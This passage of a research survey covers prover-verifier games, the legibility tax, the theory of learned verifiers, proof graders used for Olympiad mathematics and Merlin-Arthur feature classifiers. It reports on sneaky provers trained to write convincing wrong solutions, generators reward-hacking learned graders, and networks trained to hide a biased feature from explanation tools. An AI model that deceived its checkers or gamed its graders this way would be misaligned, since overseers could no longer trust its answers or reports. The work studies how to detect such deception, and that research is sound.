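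If the pilot was right, the game also teaches the sneaky prover to write wrong solutions whose errors people are more likely to miss, even as the small verifier learns to resist deception. GPT-4's ratings of short passages are consistent with this. In later rounds, GPT-4 still rated the worst passage of a sneaky solution as clearly bad, but it rated the rest as increasingly sound. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using such solutions to train models that find errors for people.

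### The legibility tax

Making answers checkable lowered accuracy. Kim and Lee's *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* cites figures of about 80% of test problems solved by the prover trained only for correctness and about 60% by the helpful prover. This 20-point gap is the legibility tax. According to OpenAI, the helpful prover kept half of the accuracy gain from training for correctness alone, which implies a starting accuracy of around 40%.

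Some users might gladly pay it. A wrong answer that someone can recognise as wrong costs them a second attempt, whereas a wrong answer that they believe may cost much more. But part of the loss may come from the way the experiment worked:

- The helpful prover's accuracy dropped towards the end of each round, possibly because the sneaky role was changing the same weights.
- The prover had no private working space. The text in which it worked out the answer was also the text that it had to make checkable, like a student who must hand in the rough notes as the final essay.
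- The comparison used a late version of the correctness-only prover. An earlier version would have been less accurate but easier to read, although Kirchner and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose when to stop.

One proposal for dealing with the second problem is to let one model solve a task by any method and train another to turn the result into a readable solution. Training a model to make its working look good may teach it to hide things there, and this approach would also avoid that by training only the second model for readability.

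### Separating the solver from the translator

Kim and Lee's 2026 "decoupled" game first trains a solver for correctness and then freezes it. A translator rewrites the solver's working for the verifier. Like the prover in OpenAI's game, the translator has two roles. In the faithful role, it must end with the solver's answer, right or wrong. In the sneaky role, it is given the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one.

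Kim and Lee also changed the definition of completeness. In OpenAI's version, a prover has to be correct on every problem, so a model that gets some problems wrong is never fully checkable, however clear its correct solutions are. Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept correct solutions. Suppose a model solves 57 problems out of 100. It meets the new condition if the verifier accepts those 57 solutions, and soundness requires the verifier to reject the other 43. This definition is closer to what users need because they have to know which answers to believe.

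They prove that the verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibria are exactly the cases in which the translator is faithful and the pair is complete and sound. The proof is similar to the earlier one, except that the solver may be wrong. In that case, the faithful translator has to defend a wrong answer, and soundness means that no wording would earn it a higher score. Switching to a different answer would earn it less, because any faithful translation gets a higher reward than any unfaithful one.

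The theorem keeps the idealised assumptions of the original. It also defines faithfulness by the final answer alone, so a translator may replace the solver's reasoning with a different argument. This is harmless for checking the answer, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know how the solver reached it.

The experiment used small models that were old by 2026. The solver and translator started from Llama-2-7b-chat, a Meta model from 2023, and the verifier from Qwen2-1.5B. Kim and Lee trained on about 16,000 grade-school problems and tested on 1,024 others.

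| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver plus faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary game, without a separate solver | 22.3% |

The translator barely reduced accuracy, but the design nearly guarantees this. Its prompt contains the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it, which the translator did 99.8% of the time on the test set. Copying the answer would preserve accuracy even if the rewritten solution were useless.

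The evidence that the translations are easier to check is much weaker. The sneaky translator needed more steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, and the faithful translations became shorter and more structured. Kim and Lee ran no tests with people.

One of their samples shows why such tests are needed. The question asks how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. The correct answer is 168. Before training, the faithful translation included the final sum, 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, it calculated today's 126 books and then stated "168" without showing the addition. The sneaky translation from the same round also calculated 126, but gave that as the answer. Both solutions contain the same calculations, and the faithful one omits the addition that would show a reader which answer is right. A single sample doesn't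 show how common this is, but it shows that a shorter solution can be harder to check.

The 22.3% for the ordinary game probably exaggerates the tax. Kim and Lee's version differed from OpenAI's in its learning algorithm, verifier loss and models, and it told the sneaky prover the correct answer. They ended it in the fourth round, when the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful prover's score. The ordinary prover also had to write its solution without working beforehand, while the translator started from the solver's working. Kim and Lee name this as another possible main cause of the gap. Giving the ordinary prover private working space would make the comparison fairer.

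### Checkability rewards without a sneaky prover

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a run of the full game, with a sneaky prover and human tests, on a current leading model. Newer research has studied parts of the game, mostly with small open models.

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) also studied training that rewards only correct answers. They removed the answer from a model's written reasoning and asked a second model to supply it, once with the question in view and once without. They counted the reasoning as sufficient if the two replies matched. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, sufficiency fell on 17 of 40 puzzle tasks during training. On a matrix task, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate results. OpenAI's observation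 is therefore not limited to one model, although sufficiency rose on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

Adding a reward for sufficiency made the reasoning clearer at about the same accuracy. Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) found something similar with a different reward in *Beyond Correctness*. They cut off a 7-billion-parameter model's solution at a random point and rewarded the model if a smaller model could finish the solution correctly. Accuracy on a standard set of competition problems was 77.0% with this reward and 76.2% with the ordinary one.

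Neither experiment found a legibility tax, but both had weaker requirements than OpenAI's. One rewarded reasoning that was sufficient to reach its answer, which includes reasoning that leads clearly to a wrong answer. The other rewarded solutions that a smaller model could finish, but that model may still miss errors in them. These rewards encourage something like completeness. Soundness requires training the verifier against wrong solutions that look right, and so far the tax has appeared only in games that include such training.

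Other projects also train both a solver and a checker. *RL Tango* (2025) trains the two together with reinforcement learning, but they cooperate, and no model is trained to fool the checker. *SPC* (2025) does include a "sneaky generator", which rewrites one step of a correct solution to make it wrong. To confirm the error without asking a person, *SPC* has a model complete the solution many times from each version of the step. The pair is used for training only if the original step leads to the right answer at least 75% of the time and the altered step never does. This improves the checker but does not by itself make the solver's writing clearer.

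Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) studied larger models that had no checkability training. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, they gave small models the opening parts of 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 open models and recorded how often the small models went on to reach the right answer. More accurate models tended to produce slightly less helpful traces, with a correlation of −0.39. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate but came eleventh for helpfulness. Kimi K2 Thinking was among the four most accurate and came first for helpfulness, so a model can be both accurate and legible.

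When small models judged solution traces for maths problems, they wrongly rejected fewer correct ones from the more helpful models. On graduate-level science questions, this link disappeared once Roytburg and colleagues controlled for trace length. They explain that checking a scientific argument requires facts that a small model doesn't know, and clear writing cannot make up for that. Both versions of the game were tested on grade-school maths, which is about the most favourable subject one could choose.

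The most advanced version of the translator idea uses a newer model without training it further. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 mini rewrite mathematical proofs as short blocks, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and then check each block separately. In one Olympiad proof, an early lemma showed that a set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later step treated the lemma as showing that all the set's nonzero members had the same sign. The checker caught the error when both statements appeared in one block.

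The block method found more of the 109 known errors in 100 research papers than asking the model to judge each paper whole. On competition proofs, both methods found around 90% of the errors, but the block method produced fewer false alarms.

The translation must match the original proof in more than its final answer, because a translator that silently repaired a gap would get a faulty proof accepted. Barkallah and colleagues therefore have a model compare the translation with the original and correct any differences before the checking starts. This comparison relies on a language model's judgment, and there is no proof that the model will notice every change.

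## How is a verifier learned, and what do its two kinds of error cost?

In the training games, the prover and the verifier change together. How much a verifier can learn is easier to determine when the prover (usually called the generator in this literature) stays fixed and the verifier learns from labelled examples. In *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) worked out how many examples a verifier needs to check step-by-step reasoning in ordinary language, which proof assistants can't check.

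### Finding the first wrong step

The verifier takes a problem and the steps so far as input, and outputs "yes" if the latest step follows from the earlier ones. To evaluate a whole solution, it checks the first step, then the first two steps together, and so on, and the first "no" marks the faulty step. Its outputs for steps after a real fault don't matter.

The theory assumes that someone has labelled each training solution as correct or marked its first faulty step. It also assumes that the learner chooses from a known family H of candidate verifiers, one of which always agrees with the labels. Nobody knows whether any family of networks contains a perfect checker of informal proofs, so the results describe a favourable case.

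The learner can then output any candidate that makes no mistakes on the training examples. A candidate that errs on at least a fraction ε of solutions gets m random examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. Since there are at most |H| bad candidates, the chance that any of them survives is below δ once

m ≥ (1/ε) · (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

With a million candidate verifiers, an error rate of 1% and 99% confidence, about 1,840 examples are enough. A trillion candidates would require only about 1,380 more. For infinite families, the bound replaces ln|H| with the VC dimension, a measure of the family's flexibility, times the logarithm of the longest solution's length.

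This is an average-case guarantee for solutions from the same source as the training data, but using the verifier can change the source. If the verifier rejects the fourth step of a solution, the generator will probably rewrite that step and try again until something passes. The rewritten solutions may look nothing like the training data, and the guarantee doesn't cover them.

### Rejecting flawed reasoning from any source

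Balcan and colleagues therefore define a stronger goal: on most problems, the verifier must reject every flawed solution, wherever it came from. The guarantee is still average-case over problems but worst-case over solutions. The number of examples needed depends on how many correct solutions each problem has.

Suppose each problem has only a few correct solutions, and a "gold standard" source supplies all of them for each training problem. If the set of possible steps is finite, the learner can generate its own negative examples. At each point in a correct solution, it marks as wrong every next step that no correct solution takes from there. Every flawed solution must contain such a step, so a verifier that rejects all these steps rejects every flawed solution. The formula above still holds, but m is now the number of training problems.

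However, this verifier rejects valid solutions that the source didn't list. It may also have to be as capable as the generator. If each problem has one correct solution and there are few possible steps, anyone could use the verifier to write the solution by trying each step until one passed.

The learner can need far more examples when problems have many correct solutions and it sees only one, chosen at random, for each training problem. To be safe, it can keep every candidate verifier that accepts all the examples, and accept a new solution only if all the remaining candidates do. The perfect verifier is always among them, so no flawed solution gets through. But in the worst case, the number of examples must grow in proportion to the number of candidates, |H|, instead of log |H|.

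Suppose the possible solutions to a problem fall into a million groups, and all the solutions are correct except those in one unknown group. The correct verifier is then one of a million candidates, each of which rejects a different group. A correct solution from group 7 eliminates only the candidate that rejects group 7. After 250,000 examples, at least 750,000 groups remain unseen. A verifier that accepts even half of the correct solutions must accept about 250,000 of these unseen groups, and there is about a one in three chance that the bad group is among them.

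Some families are much easier to learn. Suppose the learner doesn't know which of 100 axioms a solution may use. There are 2^100 candidates, but every correct solution shows that all the axioms in it are allowed, so the number of examples needed grows with the number of axioms, not the number of candidates.

### Why the two errors cost different amounts

A verifier that never accepts a flawed solution may need far more data or reject many good solutions. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how people use the verifier.

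Take a verifier that accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, and use it to filter 1,000 proposals.

| | 900 proposals are right | 100 proposals are right |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 855 | 95 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 5 | 45 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 0.6% | 32% |

The verifier is equally accurate in both columns, but a much larger share of the answers it accepts are wrong on hard problems, because the generator is usually wrong there. Accepting every right answer would only reduce that share from 32% to 31%. To get it down to 1%, the verifier would have to accept about one wrong answer in 1,000 instead of one in 20.

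Retrying makes false acceptances even more dangerous. If the verifier misjudges 5% of both right and wrong answers, and its errors are independent, then a generator that makes 50 wrong attempts at a problem it can't solve has a 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%, chance of getting at least one accepted. False rejections do less damage because a generator that can solve the problem can produce another right answer, and the verifier would reject both only 0.25% of the time.

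The 92% is only an illustration, because a learned verifier's errors on similar attempts are unlikely to be independent, and a generator that looks for the verifier's weaknesses could fool it more often.

### A budget for false acceptances

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to generators that react to the verifier. Solutions arrive one at a time, from any source and in any order. The verifier gives a verdict on each solution and then receives the correct verdict. The theory bounds the total number of mistakes instead of the error rate on random examples.

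If both kinds of mistake count equally, the verifier can follow the majority of the candidates that have been right so far. Every mistake eliminates at least half of them, so with a million candidates it makes at most 19 mistakes. A verifier that must never accept a flaw may make 999,999, all of them false rejections. Between these extremes, the developer can set a budget for false acceptances:

| False acceptances allowed | Bound on all mistakes, for a million candidates |
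|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 1,413 |
| 18 or more | 19 |

In some families, allowing a single mistake makes an even bigger difference. If exactly one of a million possible solutions is flawed, a verifier that may never accept it has to reject each solution until it has learned that it is correct. A verifier allowed one false acceptance can accept everything until it meets the flawed solution, and so makes only one mistake. Unless a false acceptance is about a million times as bad as a false rejection, the second verifier does better in the worst case.

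*Verify to Amplify* also shows how such a verifier can improve a weak generator. If the generator has a 50% chance of getting each step right, given that the earlier steps are right, it will complete a 20-step solution correctly about once in a million attempts. But if a perfect verifier checks each step and the generator retries any step that is rejected, 16 tries per step are enough to finish more than 99% of the time. The same method works with several generators, as long as at least one of them has a reasonable chance at each step.

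A learned verifier can accept flawed steps or reject good ones. The theorem limits the probability of a wrong solution to ε_s, which shrinks to zero if the verifier never accepts a flaw. False rejections make the system more likely to run out of tries and output "I don't know". The labels must also reflect progress, because a true but useless step could pass the check and leave the generator stuck.

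The verifier has to train on conversations affected by its own mistakes. A generator might behave normally until the verifier rejects a correct step, and then often propose one particular flawed step. Recordings of the generator working with a perfect verifier would never contain that situation. For a family of examples like this one, Balcan and colleagues prove that a verifier trained only on such recordings can have a false-acceptance rate higher by a factor of roughly the VC dimension, unless it rejects a large share of correct steps.

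### When the generator learns from the verifier

In reinforcement learning, the verifier's verdict is the reward, so each false acceptance reinforces a mistake. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) includes a language-model experiment in which the right answer contains several replacements but the verifier checks only the last pair. The verifier never rejects a correct answer, but it gives the same reward to a wrong answer whose last pair is right, so the reward doesn't favor the correct answer over the wrong one.

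More accurate verifiers reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two models as graders of medical and scientific answers. Before training, the weaker grader agreed with a reference panel on 76–82% of judgments and the stronger one on 92%. During training, the generator learned to satisfy more of the grading criteria, according to the grader, but the panel rejected some of these new successes. It rejected fewer with the stronger grader, but still a significant share throughout training. A grader's accuracy on ordinary answers can therefore overstate its accuracy on answers from a model trained against it.

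### A grader and a check on its criticisms

*DeepSeekMath-V2*, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is the best-known case of training against a learned grader on a large scale. A reward for correct final answers can't teach a model to write proofs, because a proof may have no final answer and a correct answer can follow from bad reasoning. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, therefore trained a verifier to read a proof, list its problems and give it a score:

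- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for a sound argument with minor errors or omissions
- 0 for a fatal error or a serious gap

The problems came from a set of 17,503 taken from a maths contest website, and mathematicians scored a sample of machine-written proofs. If the verifier used the required format, its reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and the mathematician's.

Under this reward, a verifier that gave a flawed proof the right score could earn the full reward even if it had invented the flaws it listed. Shao and colleagues closed this loophole with a second model, the meta-verifier, which judges whether the listed problems exist and justify the score. They trained it on mathematicians' ratings of the verifier's criticisms, then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating.

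The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. However, the verifier had been trained to score well with the same meta-verifier that measured this improvement, so some of the gain may come from exploiting the meta-verifier's errors. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes the training as debate-like because one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism.

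The generator then trained against the verifier. It had to grade each proof it wrote, because otherwise it tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The proof's score made up 76% of the reward and the quality of the self-assessment made up the other 24%. A generator that wrote a worthless proof and accurately explained why it was worthless could receive 0.24, while one that called the same proof perfect received nothing. Unlike OpenAI's game, the training had no sneaky prover instructed to deceive, but the generator could still be rewarded for any flaw the verifier missed.

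As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the verifier needed new labelled examples. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling by having the verifier review each proof many times and the meta-verifier check every criticism. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the reviews that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed no criticisms, the proof received a 1, which marked it as correct. Unclear cases were discarded or sent to mathematicians. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and they report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments but give no figure. The method works because confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one. However, if the verifier never reports a proof's flaw, the proof would enter the next round's training data labelled as correct.

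For the hardest problems, the finished model both generated and verified proofs. It wrote 64 proofs, reviewed each one 64 times, and used the criticisms to revise the best. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 reviews or after 16 rounds. If each review independently had a 10% chance of finding a certain flaw, all 64 would miss it about 0.1% of the time. But if each review had a 1% chance of wrongly faulting a correct proof, that proof would pass all 64 reviews 53% of the time.

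In results marked by mathematicians, the model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the best human score was 90. Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 reviews, and on the others the model usually identified real flaws in its own work. This is good evidence that the verifier was useful, though it covers only 24 problems from three contests. Shao and colleagues also report that the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on easier problems, but this evidence is weaker because their own verifier did the marking and the model had been trained to satisfy it.

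### Strict grading at the 2026 Olympiad

In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), other developers also trained a proof verifier on a meta-verifier's ratings. The verifier accepts a proof only if it passes eight separate checks. It scored 82.1 on a version of F1, which combines the two kinds of error, and substantially outperformed GPT-5.5. The combined score doesn't show how often the verifier accepts a bad proof, an error that matters most when the generator can retry.

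At the 2026 IMO, a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first AI to earn a perfect score (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). Nvidia's Nemotron system scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal threshold, but its developers published unusually detailed measurements of its graders. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, built on DeepSeek's search method and most of its reward design but dropped the reward for self-assessment.

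Nemotron used two versions of one model as its verifiers, one fine-tuned on examples and the other trained with reinforcement learning. Each judged a proof eight times, and the system accepted the proof only if all 16 judgments gave full marks. Moshkov and colleagues tested this rule and several alternatives on 300 proofs, using a jury of three outside AI models to decide which were correct. The published rates imply that 123 proofs were correct and 177 were incorrect, and the last column is calculated from these counts.

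| Verifier and votes required | Incorrect proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected | Share of accepted proofs that were incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% | 37% |
| Reinforcement-trained, 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% | 33% |
| Fine-tuned, 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% | 17% |
| Both trained versions, 16 of 16 (used) | 1.1% | 81.3% | 8% |
| Both trained versions, 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% | 38% |
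| Both trained versions, 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% | 35% |

The rule suited the search even though it rejected four out of five correct proofs. If it accepted an incorrect proof, the system stopped working on the problem and was left with that proof. Correct proofs that it rejected usually still had a high average score, so the system could revise them or submit one if nothing better appeared. The test set contained unusually many difficult, high-scoring proofs, so these percentages are useful for comparing rules but don't predict error rates elsewhere.

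The two trained versions worked well together because they missed different flaws. The fine-tuned one accepted eight incorrect proofs, and the other rejected six of those. Adding eight votes from the original model, for 24 in total, led to the rejection of two more correct proofs but neither of the two incorrect proofs that remained. One of those incorrect proofs had only a small formal defect. The other used an invalid symmetry argument to reach a conclusion that a counterexample disproved, yet all 24 votes gave it full marks.

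At the contest, the strict rule made no false acceptances. It accepted proofs for four problems, and the official human graders gave all four full marks. On the other two problems, the search reached the time limit without an accepted proof, so the system submitted its highest-ranked attempts, which earned one point each. The official total was 30 points, but Nemotron's average scores and the outside jury had each put it at about 32 because they overrated those two attempts. Moshkov and colleagues conclude that the AI graders miss some of the same errors. The jury also decided which of the 300 test proofs were correct, so human graders might have found more false acceptances than the 1.1% in the table.

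## Can a protocol guarantee that the features shown as evidence are informative?

Some classifiers explain an answer by highlighting part of the input, such as a patch of an image or a few words of a text. The highlighted part should be evidence for the answer, but a classifier can be accurate even when it isn't. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) describes a game whose measured error rates give a lower bound on how much the highlighted features reveal about the correct class.

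The game has three players, which can be neural networks. Merlin receives the whole input and its correct class, and picks a small set of features to help Arthur find that class. Morgana picks features from the same input to lead Arthur to the wrong class. Arthur receives only the chosen features, with no indication of who chose them, and answers with a class or "don't know".

### A private code and how Morgana breaks it

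Suppose a dataset has 100 photos of boats and 100 of islands, and every photo shows both sea and sky. Without Morgana, training can lead Merlin and Arthur to a private code in which Merlin shows a patch of sea for a boat and a patch of sky for an island. Arthur is then right every time, because he can infer the class from Merlin's choice of patch. But all 200 photos contain sea, so someone who learns only that a photo contains sea still has a 50% chance of guessing its class.

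Morgana can exploit this by showing sky from the boat photos and sea from the island photos, which makes Arthur wrong on all 200. Arthur's best defence is to answer "don't know" to both patches, but then Merlin can't use them either. Merlin has to show a feature that Morgana can't find in the other class, such as a hull or a palm tree.

### From two error rates to a bound

Wäldchen and colleagues define two errors for a problem with two classes:

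- **Completeness error ε_c:** the probability that Arthur fails to name the correct class from Merlin's features.
- **Soundness error ε_s:** the probability that Arthur names the wrong class from Morgana's features.

The completeness and soundness errors are each calculated by averaging over the inputs in each class and taking the higher average. "Don't know" counts as a failure for completeness but not for soundness. A tester can measure both errors on ordinary test data.

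Precision, which measures how informative a feature is, is harder to obtain. If Merlin picks a feature from a random input, its precision is the share of other inputs containing that feature that belong to the same class as the original. When the classes are equally common, the patch of sea has a precision of 0.5, and a hull that appears only in boat photos has a precision of 1. In realistic data, a feature large enough to identify the class will rarely occur twice, so precision can't be calculated simply by counting the inputs that contain it.

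The theorem bounds the average precision, Pr(M), using the two errors:

Pr(M) ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α)·ε_s / (1 − ε_c + (κ/α)·ε_s/B)

B is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller, while κ and α describe the dataset and the relative strength of Merlin and Morgana. When the classes are equally common, a precision p above 0.5 means that Merlin's features carry, on average, at least 1 − H(p) of the one bit of information needed to determine the class, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

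The proof starts with all the features that Merlin successfully uses for boats. Completeness means nearly every boat photo contains at least one of them. Soundness means few island photos do, because Morgana would have used any that were there. The features as a group therefore distinguish boats from islands. The factor κ accounts for the step from the group to the individual feature, and α accounts for the possibility that Morgana missed some.

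For two equally common classes, the formula gives these values:

| Both errors | κ/α | Precision is at least | Information is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.80 | 0.28 bits |
| 10% | 2 | 0.72 | 0.14 bits |
| 10% | 5 | 0.54 | 0.005 bits |
| 10% | 10 | 0.37 | No guarantee |
| 1% | 1 | 0.98 | 0.86 bits |
| 1% | 10 | 0.90 | 0.53 bits |
| 1% | 100 | 0.49 | No guarantee |

Unlike the theorems about equilibria, this one doesn't require any player to be optimal or training to have converged. A developer can stop at any point, measure the errors and apply the formula. But κ and α are usually unknown.

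### Asymmetric feature correlation

Asymmetric feature correlation, κ, is large when a set of features is concentrated in a few inputs of one class but spread over many inputs of the other. Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate it with 14 images. Class A has six images that each show a different fish, and one image that shows six fruits. Class B has six images that each show one of those fruits, and one image that shows all six fish.

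Merlin shows a fish for class A and a fruit for class B whenever it can, and Arthur answers accordingly. This fails only on the two crowded images, which are also the only ones where Morgana can succeed, so both errors are 1/7. But every fish appears in exactly one image of each class, so its precision is 0.5 and it carries no information about the class. Here κ is 6, and the formula gives a lower bound of 0.36 on the precision, which is correct but too low to be useful. Assuming that κ is 1 would give a false bound of 0.71, which is above the actual precision. With 99 fish and 99 fruits, both errors would fall to 1%, but the features would be just as uninformative.

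Without the two crowded images, the features do determine the class. Wäldchen and colleagues prove a general version of this for a Morgana that searches perfectly. If the best possible Arthur fails on a share ε of inputs, Merlin's features completely determine the class within a set containing at least a share 1 − ε of the inputs. However, a user with a new image can't tell whether it belongs to that set.

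The value of κ can't exceed the number of possible features in one input, which is at most 784 for square patches of a fixed size in a 28 by 28 image. If κ were that large, then even with perfect completeness and an equally strong Morgana, the bound could stay above 0.5 only if the soundness error were below 1 in 784. If a feature can be any set of pixels, the limit on κ grows exponentially with the size of the image. Wäldchen and colleagues have no way to confirm that κ is small for a real dataset. They conjecture that Merlin would have difficulty finding a deceptive set of features even where one exists, partly because the set would also have to work on new data.

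### Relative success rate

The relative success rate, α, is Morgana's rate of convincing Arthur of the wrong class divided by Merlin's rate of convincing Arthur of the right one, with both rates taken over inputs that contain one of Merlin's convincing features. Morgana only has to find features that Merlin could also find, and about as often, rather than every possible way to fool Arthur. If Morgana succeeds a tenth as often as Merlin, α is 0.1 and the formula multiplies the measured soundness error by ten.

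A weak Morgana can make Arthur appear sound even when the features he relies on are uninformative. Wäldchen and colleagues construct an example from the subset-sum problem. Every image in class A has a few nonzero pixels, whose values add up to a fixed total. Each has a counterpart in class B that contains the same pixels and many other nonzero ones. For class A, Merlin shows all the nonzero pixels, and Arthur checks the total. For class B, Merlin shows one more nonzero pixel than any class A image has, and Arthur recognises the class by the count. Arthur is always right, although the pixels shown for class A also occur in class B. To exploit this, Morgana would have to find pixels with the right total in the class B images, which is computationally hard. If Morgana always failed, the measured soundness error would be zero, but α would also be zero, so the theorem would guarantee nothing.

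In one use that Wäldchen and colleagues propose, an auditor tests a company's hiring classifier with the auditor's own Morgana. The audit is informative only if that Morgana is about as powerful as the company's Merlin. For small tables of data, the auditor can remove this doubt by trying every possible selection of entries, since there are only 3,432 ways to choose seven out of 14.

### Census records and handwritten digits

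Wäldchen and colleagues tested whether the game would expose a hidden bias. They trained a classifier on census records to accept only men, let Merlin show one entry per person, and penalised it for showing the "sex" entry. When the researchers ignored soundness, Merlin and Arthur developed a private code in which Merlin showed education for men and working hours for women, and Arthur identified the person's sex from the choice of entry.

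When they required soundness of at least 90%, Merlin went back to showing the "sex" entry despite the same penalty. A larger penalty made Merlin hide the entry again, but accuracy fell to 45%, so the discrimination stopped working. They also trained ordinary networks to hide their use of the entry from six standard explanation tools. These networks identified sex with over 98% accuracy, compared with 75% for a network that lacked the entry, yet none of the tools highlighted the entry strongly.

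The other experiment used MNIST, whose handwritten digits are simple enough for small features to recur. One feature Merlin picked from a 4 occurred in 13 images, all of them 4s. For the pairs 2 and 4, and 6 and 9, the measured precision was always above the bound, which was calculated assuming that κ/α was small. The bound was close to the measured precision for large features but fell sharply for very small ones, partly because Arthur tended to give up on one of the two classes. In a test with five digits and no Morgana, Arthur stayed accurate even when the features had become uninformative. These results fit the assumption about κ and α, but two pairs of digits are little evidence about more complicated data.

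### What informative features leave unexplained

The guarantee concerns the statistical link between a feature and the correct class. Arthur sees only the features, so the answer depends on them. But the theorem doesn't describe how Arthur's network gets from the features to the answer, or why Merlin's network chose them. Two Arthurs could have identical error rates even if, given the same patch of a boat photo, one used the shape of the hull and the other its colour.

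An informative feature also need not be a cause or a fair reason. If every boat photo in a dataset contained water and no other photo did, water would have a precision of 1, and Morgana could not show it in a photo of anything else. In the census experiment, Wäldchen and colleagues first removed the entries for marital status and relationship. When they put them back, Merlin could hide "sex" and still achieve 71% accuracy, mostly by showing "relationship", which does indicate a person's sex. The protocol makes such a feature visible, but people have to decide whether using it is discrimination.

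### Concepts instead of pixels

Scattered pixels are hard for people to interpret, and the game is hard to train on large images. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) therefore has Merlin and Morgana choose concepts instead of pixels. For photographs, an existing vision-language model, CLIP, scores how well each of 10,000 common words and phrases matches the image. Merlin and Morgana each pick 32 of these scores, and Arthur classifies the image from them. The concept model stays frozen while the three players train.

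In the table, completeness is the share of images that Arthur classified correctly with Merlin's help, and soundness is the share on which Morgana failed to make Arthur give a wrong answer. The last column comes from a separate set of runs.

| Photo collection | Pixels: completeness / soundness | Concepts: completeness / soundness | Concepts, trained without Morgana: soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
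| CIFAR-100 | 15.3% / 96.3% | 83.3% / 99.99% | 37.9% |
| ImageNet | 35.1% / 99.7% | 67.0% / 99.9% | 10.4% |
| COCOLogic | 42.6% / 97.7% | 75.4% / 97.9% | 51.8% |

The last column is the clearest evidence for the game, because without Morgana soundness collapsed while completeness remained high. The comparison with pixels is less fair, because the concept version benefits from CLIP's enormous training set, while the pixel version of Arthur saw only 32 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-100 image. Limiting Arthur to 32 concepts also reduced performance. The same kind of network reached 77.1% on ImageNet with all 10,000 scores, ten points more than with 32.

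Turan and colleagues did not calculate the information bound for these collections. They had no estimates of κ or α, and they tested soundness only against the Morgana they had trained. Precision is also nearly impossible to measure here, because two images almost never share exactly the same 32 scores. In a finite collection, such a set of scores identifies one image and therefore its class, even if the concepts are irrelevant. Turan and colleagues call the theory a "theoretical lens" and state that it gives no causal guarantee.

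Their examples show that an informative concept may still puzzle a reader. Merlin often chose "fedora" and "rodeo" for photos of cowboy hats, but its five most frequent choices for candles included "yen" and "cover".

Another experiment used computer-generated scenes in which an irrelevant property, such as a grey cube, was associated with one class. When 1% of the training scenes lacked this shortcut, the game reached 97.1% accuracy on clean test scenes, compared with 94.8% for an ordinary network using the same concepts. When every training scene had it, the game scored 94.2% and the ordinary network 95.0%. On a second, harder set of scenes, the game was more accurate in both cases. These results suggest that although Morgana can break a code that Merlin and Arthur invent, it can't reliably expose a misleading pattern present in all the data.

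### Documents as evidence

*Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2025) extends the game to a language model, Arthur, that answers questions from retrieved documents. To find the sentences that matter, the system hides each one in turn and records how the probability of the correct answer changes. Merlin then hides the sentences that matter least, and Morgana hides those that matter most. Arthur learns to answer from the original document and Merlin's version, and to avoid answering wrongly from Morgana's, declining to answer if necessary.

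In one test, Deiseroth and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. They measured soundness only on questions that the model answered correctly from the full text. Soundness was 51% before training, 28% after ordinary fine-tuning and 92% after the game. Ordinary fine-tuning had taught the model to answer whether or not the evidence was there. Accuracy on unaltered documents was about the same after either kind of training, at 84% and 86%.

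The information bound is less well supported, because this version of the formula leaves out κ and α. With 90% completeness and soundness, it gives a bound of 0.28 bits, as in the first row of the table of bounds, but the fish and fruit example shows that this bound can be false when κ is large.

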